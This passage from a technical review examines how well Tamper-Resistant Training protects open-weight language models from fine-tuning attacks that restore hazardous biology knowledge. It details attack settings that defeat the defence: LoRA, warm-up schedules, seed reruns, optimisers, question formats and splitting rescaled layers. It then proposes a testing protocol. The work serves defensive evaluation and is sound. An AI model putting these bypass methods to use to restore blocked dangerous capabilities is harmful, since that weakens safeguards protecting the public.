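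Progress on images has been slow, even with a norm bound on the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* says that adversarial training is still robust in practice but scales poorly to larger models, doesn't transfer to other kinds of attack and lowers ordinary accuracy. Training against simulated fine-tuning attacks has shown similar weaknesses, and it doesn't have the benefit of a bound. Defenders of open-weight models therefore have more reason to use their one advantage over image defenders, which is the chance to remove what the attacker is looking for.

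## Testing the trained model against attacks it has not seen

Outside researchers have tested TAR repeatedly, because its developers released the weights of their biology model along with the code. The developers' own tests had already shown that fine-tuning with LoRA or at a low learning rate restores most of the blocked knowledge. The two LoRA attacks restored 81% and 95% of the undefended model's margin above guessing, and the two attacks at the low learning rate restored 77% and 79%. The LoRA attacks otherwise used the same settings as attacks that failed.

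The LoRA result is surprising because LoRA trains fewer than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so it should be the weaker attack. Training a model against full fine-tuning evidently doesn't protect it against every more limited attack.

The highest learning rate Tamirisa and colleagues tested, $4 \times 10^{-5}$, was also the highest in their simulated attacks, so their results don't show whether the model resists attacks at higher rates than those it was trained against.

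### The same attacks with the data in a different order

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) downloaded the biology model and attacked it in six ways, four from the first release of the TAR paper and two new. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training passages. Every run lasted 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Their main results are for corrected weights, which TAR's developers released in October 2024 and asked them to use.

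The table compares accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after each attack:

| Attack | First release of TAR | Five runs by Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set, batches of 32 | Near guessing | Near guessing to above 60% |
| Forget set, batches of 64 | About 45% | 45% or lower to above 60% |
| Forget set, 30-step warm-up | Near guessing | Near guessing to above 60% |
| Forget set, LoRA | Mostly recovered | Mostly recovered |
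| Forget set, 100-step warm-up and decay | Not tested | Mostly recovered in every run |
| Retain set, 100-step warm-up and decay | Not tested | Mostly recovered |

The originally published figures all fell within the range of the repeated runs, so they were accurate as single measurements. But for each of the first three attacks, at least one of the five runs exceeded 60%, so an attacker could have broken the defense by repeating a failed attack.

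TAR's developers set their code to shuffle the data, but a software library that prepares the data for several GPUs could switch the shuffling off or replace the user's random seed with its own. Repeated runs could then process the passages in the same order, which made the results look more consistent than they were. Qi and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

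RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise, also failed the same check, so the problem isn't specific to training against simulated attacks. At two of the three learning rates tested, in the worst of five runs, the attack left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended model given the same attack.

### Changing the schedule, the software and the text

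The new attack on the forget set differs from the 30-step warm-up attack only in its learning-rate schedule. The rate rises for 100 steps instead of 30 and then declines gradually instead of staying constant. With this change, an attack that had sometimes failed always recovered most of the blocked knowledge.

The change added no noticeable computation. Qi and colleagues estimate $8.8 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations for each version, which would take about two hours on one A100 at the speed assumed earlier for TAR.

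All six attacks were generally more stable and more successful when run with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face than with TAR's own code. A defender who tests only with custom code may therefore think a defense is strong when the attack was poor.

Their last attack trained the model only on passages from the retain set, which TAR is supposed to let the model keep, and still restored most of the accuracy on the biology questions. TAR's developers had also tried retain-set attacks, at a constant learning rate. In their revised results, those attacks left accuracy at 30% or below over 500 steps. The longer run, the new schedule or both could explain the difference.

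However, these passages may have contained useful biology. The developers had sorted them by whether they dealt with cellular biology, so text on other branches of biology could have ended up in the retain set. Even so, the result matters for ordinary users, who might restore the knowledge by accident.

TAR's biology training had, as a side effect, lowered the model's scores on chemistry and cybersecurity. Some attack runs raised those scores too, although the attacker had trained only on biology passages or the retain set.

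### Asking the questions in another format

The first set of released weights had a weakness that an attacker could exploit without any training. WMDP is normally scored by giving the model a plain question with four options and checking which of the letters A to D it considers most likely. Qi and colleagues varied the format by adding a marker for the beginning of the text, by wrapping the question in Llama's chat format, or by doing both. The table shows accuracy in percent, before any fine-tuning:

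| Question format | Undefended Llama | First TAR weights | Corrected TAR weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Plain, with start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Chat, with start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

In the standard test, the first TAR model appeared to know nothing. Adding a single marker raised its score by almost 16 points.

Even these figures understate the model's accuracy. In the chat format, it usually answered in sentences instead of starting with a letter, and the standard scoring misses such answers. When GPT-4o or human readers identified the chosen option from the full text, accuracy was above 45%.

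The corrected weights don't have this weakness. But the undefended model's score also varied by 23 points between formats, so comparing a defended model with an undefended one is meaningful only if both receive the questions in the same format.

### What the correction changed

The first release described TAR as resistant to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. It reported that nearly all of the 28 attacks on the biology model left its accuracy near random guessing, and it identified LoRA fine-tuning as the unsolved problem.

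Besides the faulty shuffling, the retain data mistakenly included biology text that belonged in the forget set, so part of the training preserved knowledge that the rest was meant to block. That probably explains why the model with the first weights still answered so many questions in the chat format.

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge both errors and narrow the claim. After fixing the shuffling, they found that the resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000, so they shortened the test attacks to 500 steps. At that length, the two 5,000-step attacks would have duplicated two others, which probably explains why the number of attacks fell from 28 to 26.

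The new numbers also change some conclusions about how TAR works. The table gives average accuracy on the biology questions after the attacks, in percent:

| Version of TAR | First release | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Without Random Mapping | 46.9 | 35.5 |
| Without mixed-data attackers | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$ instead of 4 | 40.8 | 39.9 |

In the first release, Random Mapping seemed to add 15.6 points of resistance, and the developers called all the main components critical. In the revised results, Random Mapping adds almost nothing, and the higher loss weight and simulating attackers with mixed data each help about half as much as before. The two sets of experiments differ in training data and attack length, so the comparison can't show which change had the most effect.

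After the correction, TAR still has an advantage over ordinary unlearning within 500 steps against most of the attacks tested, but the claim about 5,000 steps no longer holds. The evidence that this advantage comes from the simulated attacks is now stronger.

The revised claim is compatible with most of what Qi and colleagues found, since their attacks ran for 1,000 steps, twice as long as the claim covers. But they measured accuracy only at the end of each attack, and the revised tests don't include a 100-step warm-up followed by decay, so it is still unclear whether TAR would withstand that schedule for 500 steps.

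Qi and colleagues also object to using an average as the main result. Of the 28 attacks in the first release, 20 trained on the same passages with different settings, and only two used LoRA, so the most effective attack had little influence on the average.

The average in the revised results depends heavily on how the attacks are weighted, and the original weights are arbitrary. Under another arbitrary weighting, the attacks with Adadelta, a resetting learning rate, a low learning rate and LoRA would each count for a fifth of the average, and all the other attacks together would count for the last fifth. The average would then be about 50% instead of 35.2%.

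### Damage that the original tests missed

TAR's developers measured the general ability of their knowledge models mainly with MMLU. A wider set of tests gives a much worse picture. In the table, the last two rows show how often the model complied with harmful requests, so lower is better. All figures are percentages except for MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10:

| Test | Undefended | First TAR weights | Corrected TAR weights |
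|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The model often produced gibberish on the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests, which need longer answers than MMLU. When given a word problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, it wrote a few words and then produced fragments of code and foreign languages.

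These figures are also favourable, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the start marker and kept the better result. With the marker, the corrected TAR model solved none of the programming problems. Without it, the model's MT-Bench score fell to 2.3, while the undefended model's score barely changed. This sensitivity to the marker might help explain the very low MT-Bench score that the LLM-GAT project measured for its own TAR model.

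The damage was worst on topics close to the blocked subject. The researchers asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model, here GPT-2, to predict. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR weights and 16.4 for the corrected ones. Removing the leaked text from the retain data made the model better at withholding dangerous biology but worse at discussing ordinary biology.

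The last two rows of the table show that training the model to block knowledge of biology also unintentionally made it more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, perhaps because the training eroded Meta's refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can. A developer who checked only the WMDP score would have missed this.

### Later benchmarks and comparisons

In *TAMPERTEST*, Dahlgren and Muhamed score models by multiplying safety by general ability. The TAR model scored 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text), lower than the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0.316 and the top scorer, Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, at 0.358.

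If all the questions had four options, guessing every answer would give a score of $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$. TAR's result is lower.

The attacks were fairly easy for TAR to resist. All of them trained every weight at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, one of the rates in TAR's simulations. Each ran for 500 steps with batches of eight, or 4,000 training examples. That is about as many as in a single simulated attack, although each example could be longer. The benchmark also used only 100 questions per test, so small differences between models mean little.

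Outside tests such as the one by Hossain and colleagues have found little protection for refusal. In one of the PATCHER paper's comparisons, an attacked TAR model complied with 91.2% of harmful requests, more than a model with ordinary refusal training. But TAR was a baseline for the paper's own method and was mostly run with much smaller batches than in the original recipe, so the results may underestimate TAR.

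Kuo and colleagues found that methods that don't use fine-tuning also raised harmful compliance in defended models. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and the study by Qi and colleagues as evidence that TAR and SEAM remain brittle under simple variations of fine-tuning.

*Deep Ignorance* studied a very different approach, filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues cite it as one of two examples of models resisting thousands of steps of fine-tuning. TAR's revised claim covers 500 steps, but the two figures come from different models and attacks, so their ratio doesn't measure how much better filtering works. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model already exists. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may have done well for a related reason, because Microsoft trained it on carefully produced synthetic text.

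### What TAR withstood

The table sorts the attacks on TAR's biology model by outcome. "Withstood" means accuracy on the biology questions stayed at 30% or below, and "not withstood" means it reached about 60% or most of the lost accuracy returned. The remaining attacks fell in between or had results that varied between runs.

| Outcome | Attack | WMDP biology after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Withstood | All weights, simulated learning rates, 500 steps | 30% or below |
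| Withstood | The same, with batches of 32 or 128 | 30% or below |
| Withstood | The same, with biology text not used in training | 30% or below |
| Withstood | Other question formats, no fine-tuning (corrected weights) | 24% to 25% |
| Partly | Adadelta optimiser, 500 steps | 43% to 44% |
| Partly | Learning rate that falls and resets, 500 steps | 52% to 53% |
| Partly | All weights, simulated learning rate, 1,000 steps | Near guessing to above 60% |
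| Not withstood | Learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, 500 steps | 60% to 61% |
| Not withstood | LoRA, 500 steps | 62% to 68% |
| Not withstood | Forget set, long warm-up and decay, 1,000 steps | Mostly recovered |
| Not withstood | Retain set, long warm-up and decay, 1,000 steps | Mostly recovered |
| Not withstood | Training on questions like those in the test | Above 60% after 66 to 126 steps |

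The last row comes from tests by Rosati and colleagues and covers the four out of five learning rates at which their attack succeeded. The table omits refusal because TAR's refusal model did not withstand fine-tuning in the developers' own tests either.

### A minimum test protocol

Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible way of tampering with a model would take too much computation to be practical. Most developers of leading open-weight models report no tampering tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only such model they know of whose developer reported testing it against fine-tuning attacks before release.

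A defender can still make a precise claim about a limited set of attacks. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and it promises nothing about the sixteenth. The following protocol draws on their checklist and on the failures described above:

1. State the limits of the claim before testing, including the maximum number of steps, the amount of data and any excluded methods. If the claim excludes LoRA, say so next to the main result.
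2. Cover the ordinary options within those limits. A reasonable minimum is full-parameter training and LoRA, three learning rates (one well below and one above the simulated range), a constant schedule and one with warm-up and decay, and both harmful and harmless text. That makes 24 combinations.
3. Use well-established training software, and check that the order of the data really changes between runs.
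4. Run each combination with at least five data orders, and repeat the strongest more often. If an attack succeeds with one order in five, five runs have a 33% chance of missing it. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.
5. Run each combination on an undefended copy of the model as well.
6. Keep the test questions out of the training and attack data. In the original RepNoise experiments, 75.3% of the test examples also appeared in both.
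7. Ask the questions in several formats and read complete answers, before and after each attack.
8. Test mathematics, programming, conversation, harmless questions close to the blocked subject, and refusal of other harmful requests.
9. Study how the defense works and design at least one attack against it.
10. Report the strongest attack alongside the average, with the results of every run.

Testing each of the 24 combinations with five data orders takes 120 runs, and the undefended copy adds 24. By the earlier estimate for TAR, these 144 runs would take about 250 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,000-step attacks, more than twice the computation needed to train the defense.

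## Telling a broken optimiser from a removed capability

Even a thorough set of tests does not show why an attack failed. One possible reason is removal, where the knowledge is gone from the weights and the attacker has to find it elsewhere and teach it to the model again. Another is obstruction, where the knowledge is still there but the attacker's training steps fail to bring it out. Obstruction depends on the training settings as much as on the weights, so an attacker who changes the settings may recover all the knowledge without supplying any facts.

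### How training can stall

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give an example with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. The input $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model outputs $abX$, and the attacker wants it to output $X$. The attacker's loss and its gradients are:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (ab-1)\,b, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (ab-1)\,a$$

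If $a = 0$, the output is 0 for every input, whatever the value of $b$. With $b = 1$, the gradient for $a$ is −1, and a single step with a learning rate of 1 solves the task. With $b = 0$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The second model is hardly safer, even though it looks unbreakable, because an attacker who first sets both weights to 0.01 gets the loss below 0.001 in seven steps.

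Extreme curvature makes the steps too large. Along a direction with curvature $c$, gradient descent is unstable unless the learning rate is below $2/c$. If the defender raises the curvature in one direction to a million, the attacker has to keep the learning rate below $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At that rate, covering half the distance to the goal in a direction with curvature 1 takes about 350,000 steps. If the attacker uses a higher rate, the weights overshoot, the gradients explode and the model breaks.

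Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef, a defense based on this principle. It takes a few weight matrices and greatly increases how strongly they stretch their inputs in certain directions (their largest singular values). It then inserts layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay the same. They applied SpecDef to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without any unlearning, so the released model could still answer biology questions. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack at five learning rates broke the model, on average within 16 steps. The defense had removed no capability, so it worked purely by obstructing fine-tuning.

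A model can also collapse into near-uniform output, giving every token about the same probability. The gradient at the output is then strong, even though the collapse looks like a vanishing gradient. The gradient with respect to the correct token's score is $p(c) - 1$, where $p(c)$ is the token's probability. For a uniform guess, that is almost −1, close to its maximum magnitude. If training still makes no progress, the gradient may be shrinking on its way back through the layers, the steps may be overshooting, or the updates for different passages may be cancelling out.

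### What TAR's high entropy means

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their biology model for 1,000 steps. For about the first 200 steps, its entropy stayed close to the maximum of about 11.8, the level of a uniform guess. They take this as clear evidence that the training works as intended, and it is, because TAR's loss rewards uncertainty on biology text after an attack.

But forgetting biology wouldn't have this effect. Someone who has never studied cells can still guess that "of" often comes before "the" and that sentences end with a full stop. A model that had lost only its biology could do the same, and its loss on a biology passage would probably be well below 5. A loss near 11.8 means the model can't predict even the ordinary English in these passages.

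The loss later fell to a plateau above 7, which supports the same conclusion. A new language model usually passes through a loss of roughly 7 early in ordinary pretraining, once it has learned which tokens are common. After 1,000 steps on biology text, the attacked TAR model may therefore have relearned little more than token frequencies.

The damage also affected other subjects. During Dahlgren and Muhamed's attacks, the TAR model's general accuracy fell to 14%, whereas removing only its knowledge of biology would have left history and arithmetic intact.

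A broken model can still have lost the knowledge, so none of this proves that the biology was still in the weights. The successful attacks are better evidence that it was. LoRA training brought the model to within 2.5 points of the undefended one in 500 steps, and so short a run is unlikely to have taught a whole field from nothing. Qi and colleagues restored most of the accuracy by training only on the retain set, although some passages in that set may have contained useful biology. They conclude that unlearned information is often still in a model and easy to recover.

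### Would a new model learn faster?

One way to separate the two explanations is to train a randomly initialised model on the attacker's text and compare its loss curve with the defended model's. The random model starts with no learned capabilities, so if it learns faster, a missing capability can't explain the defended model's slowness, and something in the defended weights must be slowing the training.

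Tamirisa and colleagues don't report a comparison between the attacked TAR model and a new model. The new model would start at about the same loss and could plausibly catch up within 1,000 steps. A fair test would use the best learning rate for each model, because pretraining normally uses much higher rates than fine-tuning.

A new model that trained faster wouldn't help an attacker directly, because it would soon learn common words but still score about 25% on WMDP. Its speed would be a reason for the attacker to keep the downloaded weights and change the training method. TAR's own tests show how much this can gain, since LoRA reached 68%, far above what any new model would score after 500 steps of training.

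Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made a similar comparison with BERT-Tiny. They trained it on a classification task, then scrubbed the ability while preserving another one, and counted the steps needed to recover it:

| Starting model | Accuracy before attack | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, never taught the task | about 50% | 75 |
| Taught the task, then scrubbed | 53.4% | 252 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | over 1,000 |

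The scrubbed model took more than three times as long to learn the task as a model that had never learned it, so the scrubbing had left an obstacle to learning. It still learned much faster than a model with random weights, probably because it had kept the general features from pretraining.

They then rescaled one scrubbed model without changing its answers. An attention layer compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, the queries and the keys. Multiplying one matrix by 32 and dividing the other by 32 leaves the product unchanged but changes how fast each matrix learns. After the rescaling, recovery took 25 steps instead of 280. The attack batches and the range of learning rates were the same, so differences in the model's knowledge can't explain the speed-up, though they report the rescaling for only one seed.

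### Looking for the knowledge directly

Recovery speed alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is still there, because obstructed training can slow recovery and an easy task can speed it up. A better test is to train the model on some facts and ask it about others, which exposed hidden knowledge under RMU.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran this test on RepNoise. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they found that the fine-tuned RepNoise model matched the accuracy of the fine-tuned original model. They didn't run the test on TAR, noting that Tamirisa and colleagues had already shown that TAR was weak against LoRA.

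Researchers can also try to read the knowledge from a model's hidden states without changing its weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small text-generating decoder on each layer of models treated with various unlearning methods. The decoders recovered much of the supposedly forgotten content, including on WMDP. The paper concludes that the methods mainly stop the model from using the knowledge in its output and leave it in the hidden states. A model can therefore fail multiple-choice questions even when a decoder can recover the answers.

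A decoder test needs a control, because the decoder can learn the answers from its own training examples. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, a simple decoder extracted 0.115 nats of information about the task from the scrubbed model's last layer, but 0.140 from the same layer of a random network. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) By this measure, the scrubbed model's last layer retained nothing about the task, yet the ability came back quickly.

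Nobody appears to have published decoder tests of this kind for TAR. The most useful version would run the decoder before the attack and again during the first 200 steps, when the output is close to uniform. If the decoder could still answer biology questions during those steps, the knowledge would still be in the model despite the near-uniform output.

### Running the diagnostics on TAR

Each of the following checks changes something about the attack or measures something besides its success. The results come from the tests by Tamirisa, Qi, Rosati, Dahlgren and their colleagues, and percentages are accuracy on WMDP biology questions unless the table says otherwise:

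| Check | Sign of obstruction | Result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | Knowledge returns | About 60% at $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Long warm-up, then decay | Knowledge returns | Mostly recovered |
| Another optimiser | Knowledge returns with some | 43% to 44% with Adadelta, 62% with Sophia |
| Harmless training first | Knowledge returns without biology text | 30% after economics, mostly recovered after the retain set |
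| Size of the gradients | Close to zero, or exploding | Not clearly either |
| Ordinary accuracy after the attack | Falls too | 14% on general questions |
| Training from scratch | A new model learns faster | Not tested |

A successful attack is usually more informative than a failed one. In one test by Rosati and colleagues, TAR scored only 31% after 510 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Those steps could move the weights only about half as far as 500 steps at $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the low score may mean that the attack stopped too early rather than that TAR resists small steps. A tester who lowers the learning rate should also allow more steps.

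Training on ordinary text first is a useful test because it can prepare a model for an attack without teaching it anything dangerous. The tester trains on ordinary text until the model is stable, then on the forget set. If the ordinary text alone brings the knowledge back, that knowledge must still have been in the weights, provided that nothing relevant slipped into the text. The result also depends on the training settings. TAR's economics run used a low learning rate and restored almost nothing, so it can't rule out obstruction.

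The choice of optimiser matters too. Rosati and colleagues tried three that adapt to the shape of the loss surface in different ways. Sophia brought a TAR model past 60% in an average of 86 steps at its lowest learning rate, compared with 126 for AdamW at the same rate. Muon left it at about 30%, but was also slow on the undefended model. AdaHessian worked well on the undefended model but broke the TAR model at every learning rate, possibly because it takes large steps where the surface looks flat. Only Sophia undid TAR easily, although Rosati and colleagues say that such optimisers undo earlier defenses very easily.

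They also looked for the cause of the resistance. None of the defended models had unusually large singular values, so none worked like SpecDef. At the start of an attack, the defended models' gradients were often larger than the undefended model's. When RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted successfully, their gradients then became small and the loss stopped changing. They don't describe this pattern for TAR. Larger batches made little difference to most of the defenses, so gradient noise probably isn't the main obstacle.

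Their explanation is that the harmful loss is flat along the particular directions an attack would take, while the rest of the surface is normal. To test it, they used SpecDef with a multiplier of only ten, which sharpens the surface without breaking the model. Three of the defended models and the undefended one responded as follows:

| Model | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
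| Undefended | 100 | 20 | 63% |
| RMU | over 510 | 23 | 62% |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 26 | 63% |
| TAR | over 510 | 70 | 51% |

RMU and RepNoise lost nearly all their resistance. TAR's result is less clear because its accuracy varied widely and at least one run broke the model. The undefended model also learned five times as fast after the change, so the change probably acts partly like a higher learning rate, which alone had already defeated this TAR model in 66 steps.

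Together, the checks are better evidence that TAR obstructs fine-tuning than that it removes the capability. They don't identify a single mechanism, and TAR may also have removed some biology knowledge.

### How far slowing an attack can go

A defender might accept obstruction if it slowed every attack enough. Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow attacks. The defender could trap the attacker at a high point of the loss surface with no downhill path, but such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find, and easy to escape with a little random noise. Moving the weights further from the attacker's goal doesn't help much either, because a pretrained model starts close to almost any task. The remaining option is to use the curvature of the loss surface, as SpecDef does.

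The paper then proves that an attacker can easily undo this defence. If a matrix stretches its input by a factor of $M$, the attacker can split it into $k$ layers that each stretch by only $M^{1/k}$. A factor of a billion spread over four layers is about 178 per layer. In the paper's experiment, adding three layers was enough to defeat a multiplier of a billion, and the attack reached 61% on WMDP in 30 steps.

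Protecting every layer increases the compute an attack needs, but not by much. In a test on a model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed a model about four times as large to undo a multiplier of 100,000, and about ten times as large for 10 million. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the inserted layers can use less compute by multiplying the matrices back together.

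The proof covers defenses that raise curvature through the weight matrices, so it doesn't apply directly to TAR, whose singular values are normal. Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing convergence to prevent accidents, such as a user unintentionally training away a model's refusals, but not to stop determined attackers. SpecDef isn't well suited to preventing accidents either, because it blocks fine-tuning on every subject.

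Removing a capability doesn't guarantee slow recovery either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that no measure of the information in a released model can guarantee this by itself. In the two-weight example, the model has no information about the task but learns it in one step.

They also tested the idea on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance*, one of which had dangerous biology filtered out of its pretraining data. They rescaled the query and key matrices, again without changing the models' answers, and fine-tuned each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent:

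| Model | Queries multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions and more than half of it on the held-out ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous text. These results suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once testers account for the effects of rescaling.

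These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The filtered model was still six points behind on the held-out questions, which are the better test of missing knowledge, though the gap is uncertain with only three seeds. The comparison also applied a helpful rescaling only to the filtered model, and the unfiltered model might have pulled ahead again if it had been rescaled too. The experiment does show that one model recovering more slowly than another doesn't prove that it knows less.

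### When the attack ruins the model

Defenders can reasonably argue that an attacker wants a working model, so an attack that leaves a broken one has failed, whatever the cause. Tamirisa and colleagues take this view, as do Zloczower and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues score their tests similarly, counting a run as a win for the defender when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubles.

The reply is right about a single run, but an attacker whose model collapses loses only that attempt. The collapse is easy to notice because the training loss stays high, and the attacker can start again from the original download. When Qi and colleagues ran attacks on TAR five times each, three of the attacks succeeded at least once. Each run takes about two GPU-hours, so five take about ten.

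An attacker could also try to repair a collapsed model by training it further on ordinary text. Tamirisa and colleagues don't report whether this would restore the model's general ability. Qi and colleagues recovered most of the biology accuracy by training on the retain set, but they started from the released weights, so their result doesn't show that ordinary text can repair a collapsed model.

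The attacked model also doesn't have to be good at everything. Kuo and colleagues note that an attacker can keep two models, sending harmful requests to the altered one and everything else to the intact one. Such an attacker would hardly mind if the altered model lost a few points on general tests, but a collapse as deep as TAR's would still matter, because a model that guesses uniformly can't answer harmful requests either.

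Honest users are worse off than attackers. An attacker expects resistance and searches for settings that avoid it, while an ordinary user is likely to pick a standard optimiser and a common learning rate such as $2 \times 10^{-5}$, where TAR is strongest. Even a small amount of biology text could cause trouble. During training, TAR first measures its loss after four steps of the simulated attack, when some of the simulated attackers have trained on only 256 forget-set passages. The defender is already training the model at that point to give near-uniform output on biology text. A hospital with a few hundred such passages in its data could trigger the same response, though nobody has tested how many are needed when they are scattered through other text.

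The user could start again from the original weights, as an attacker would, but might not know what went wrong. A developer who releases a model like this should publish a description of the forget set and a tool for finding similar text in a user's data. These would help a hospital remove a few stray passages, but they wouldn't help a biology department, whose data is almost entirely text that the model can't safely learn from.
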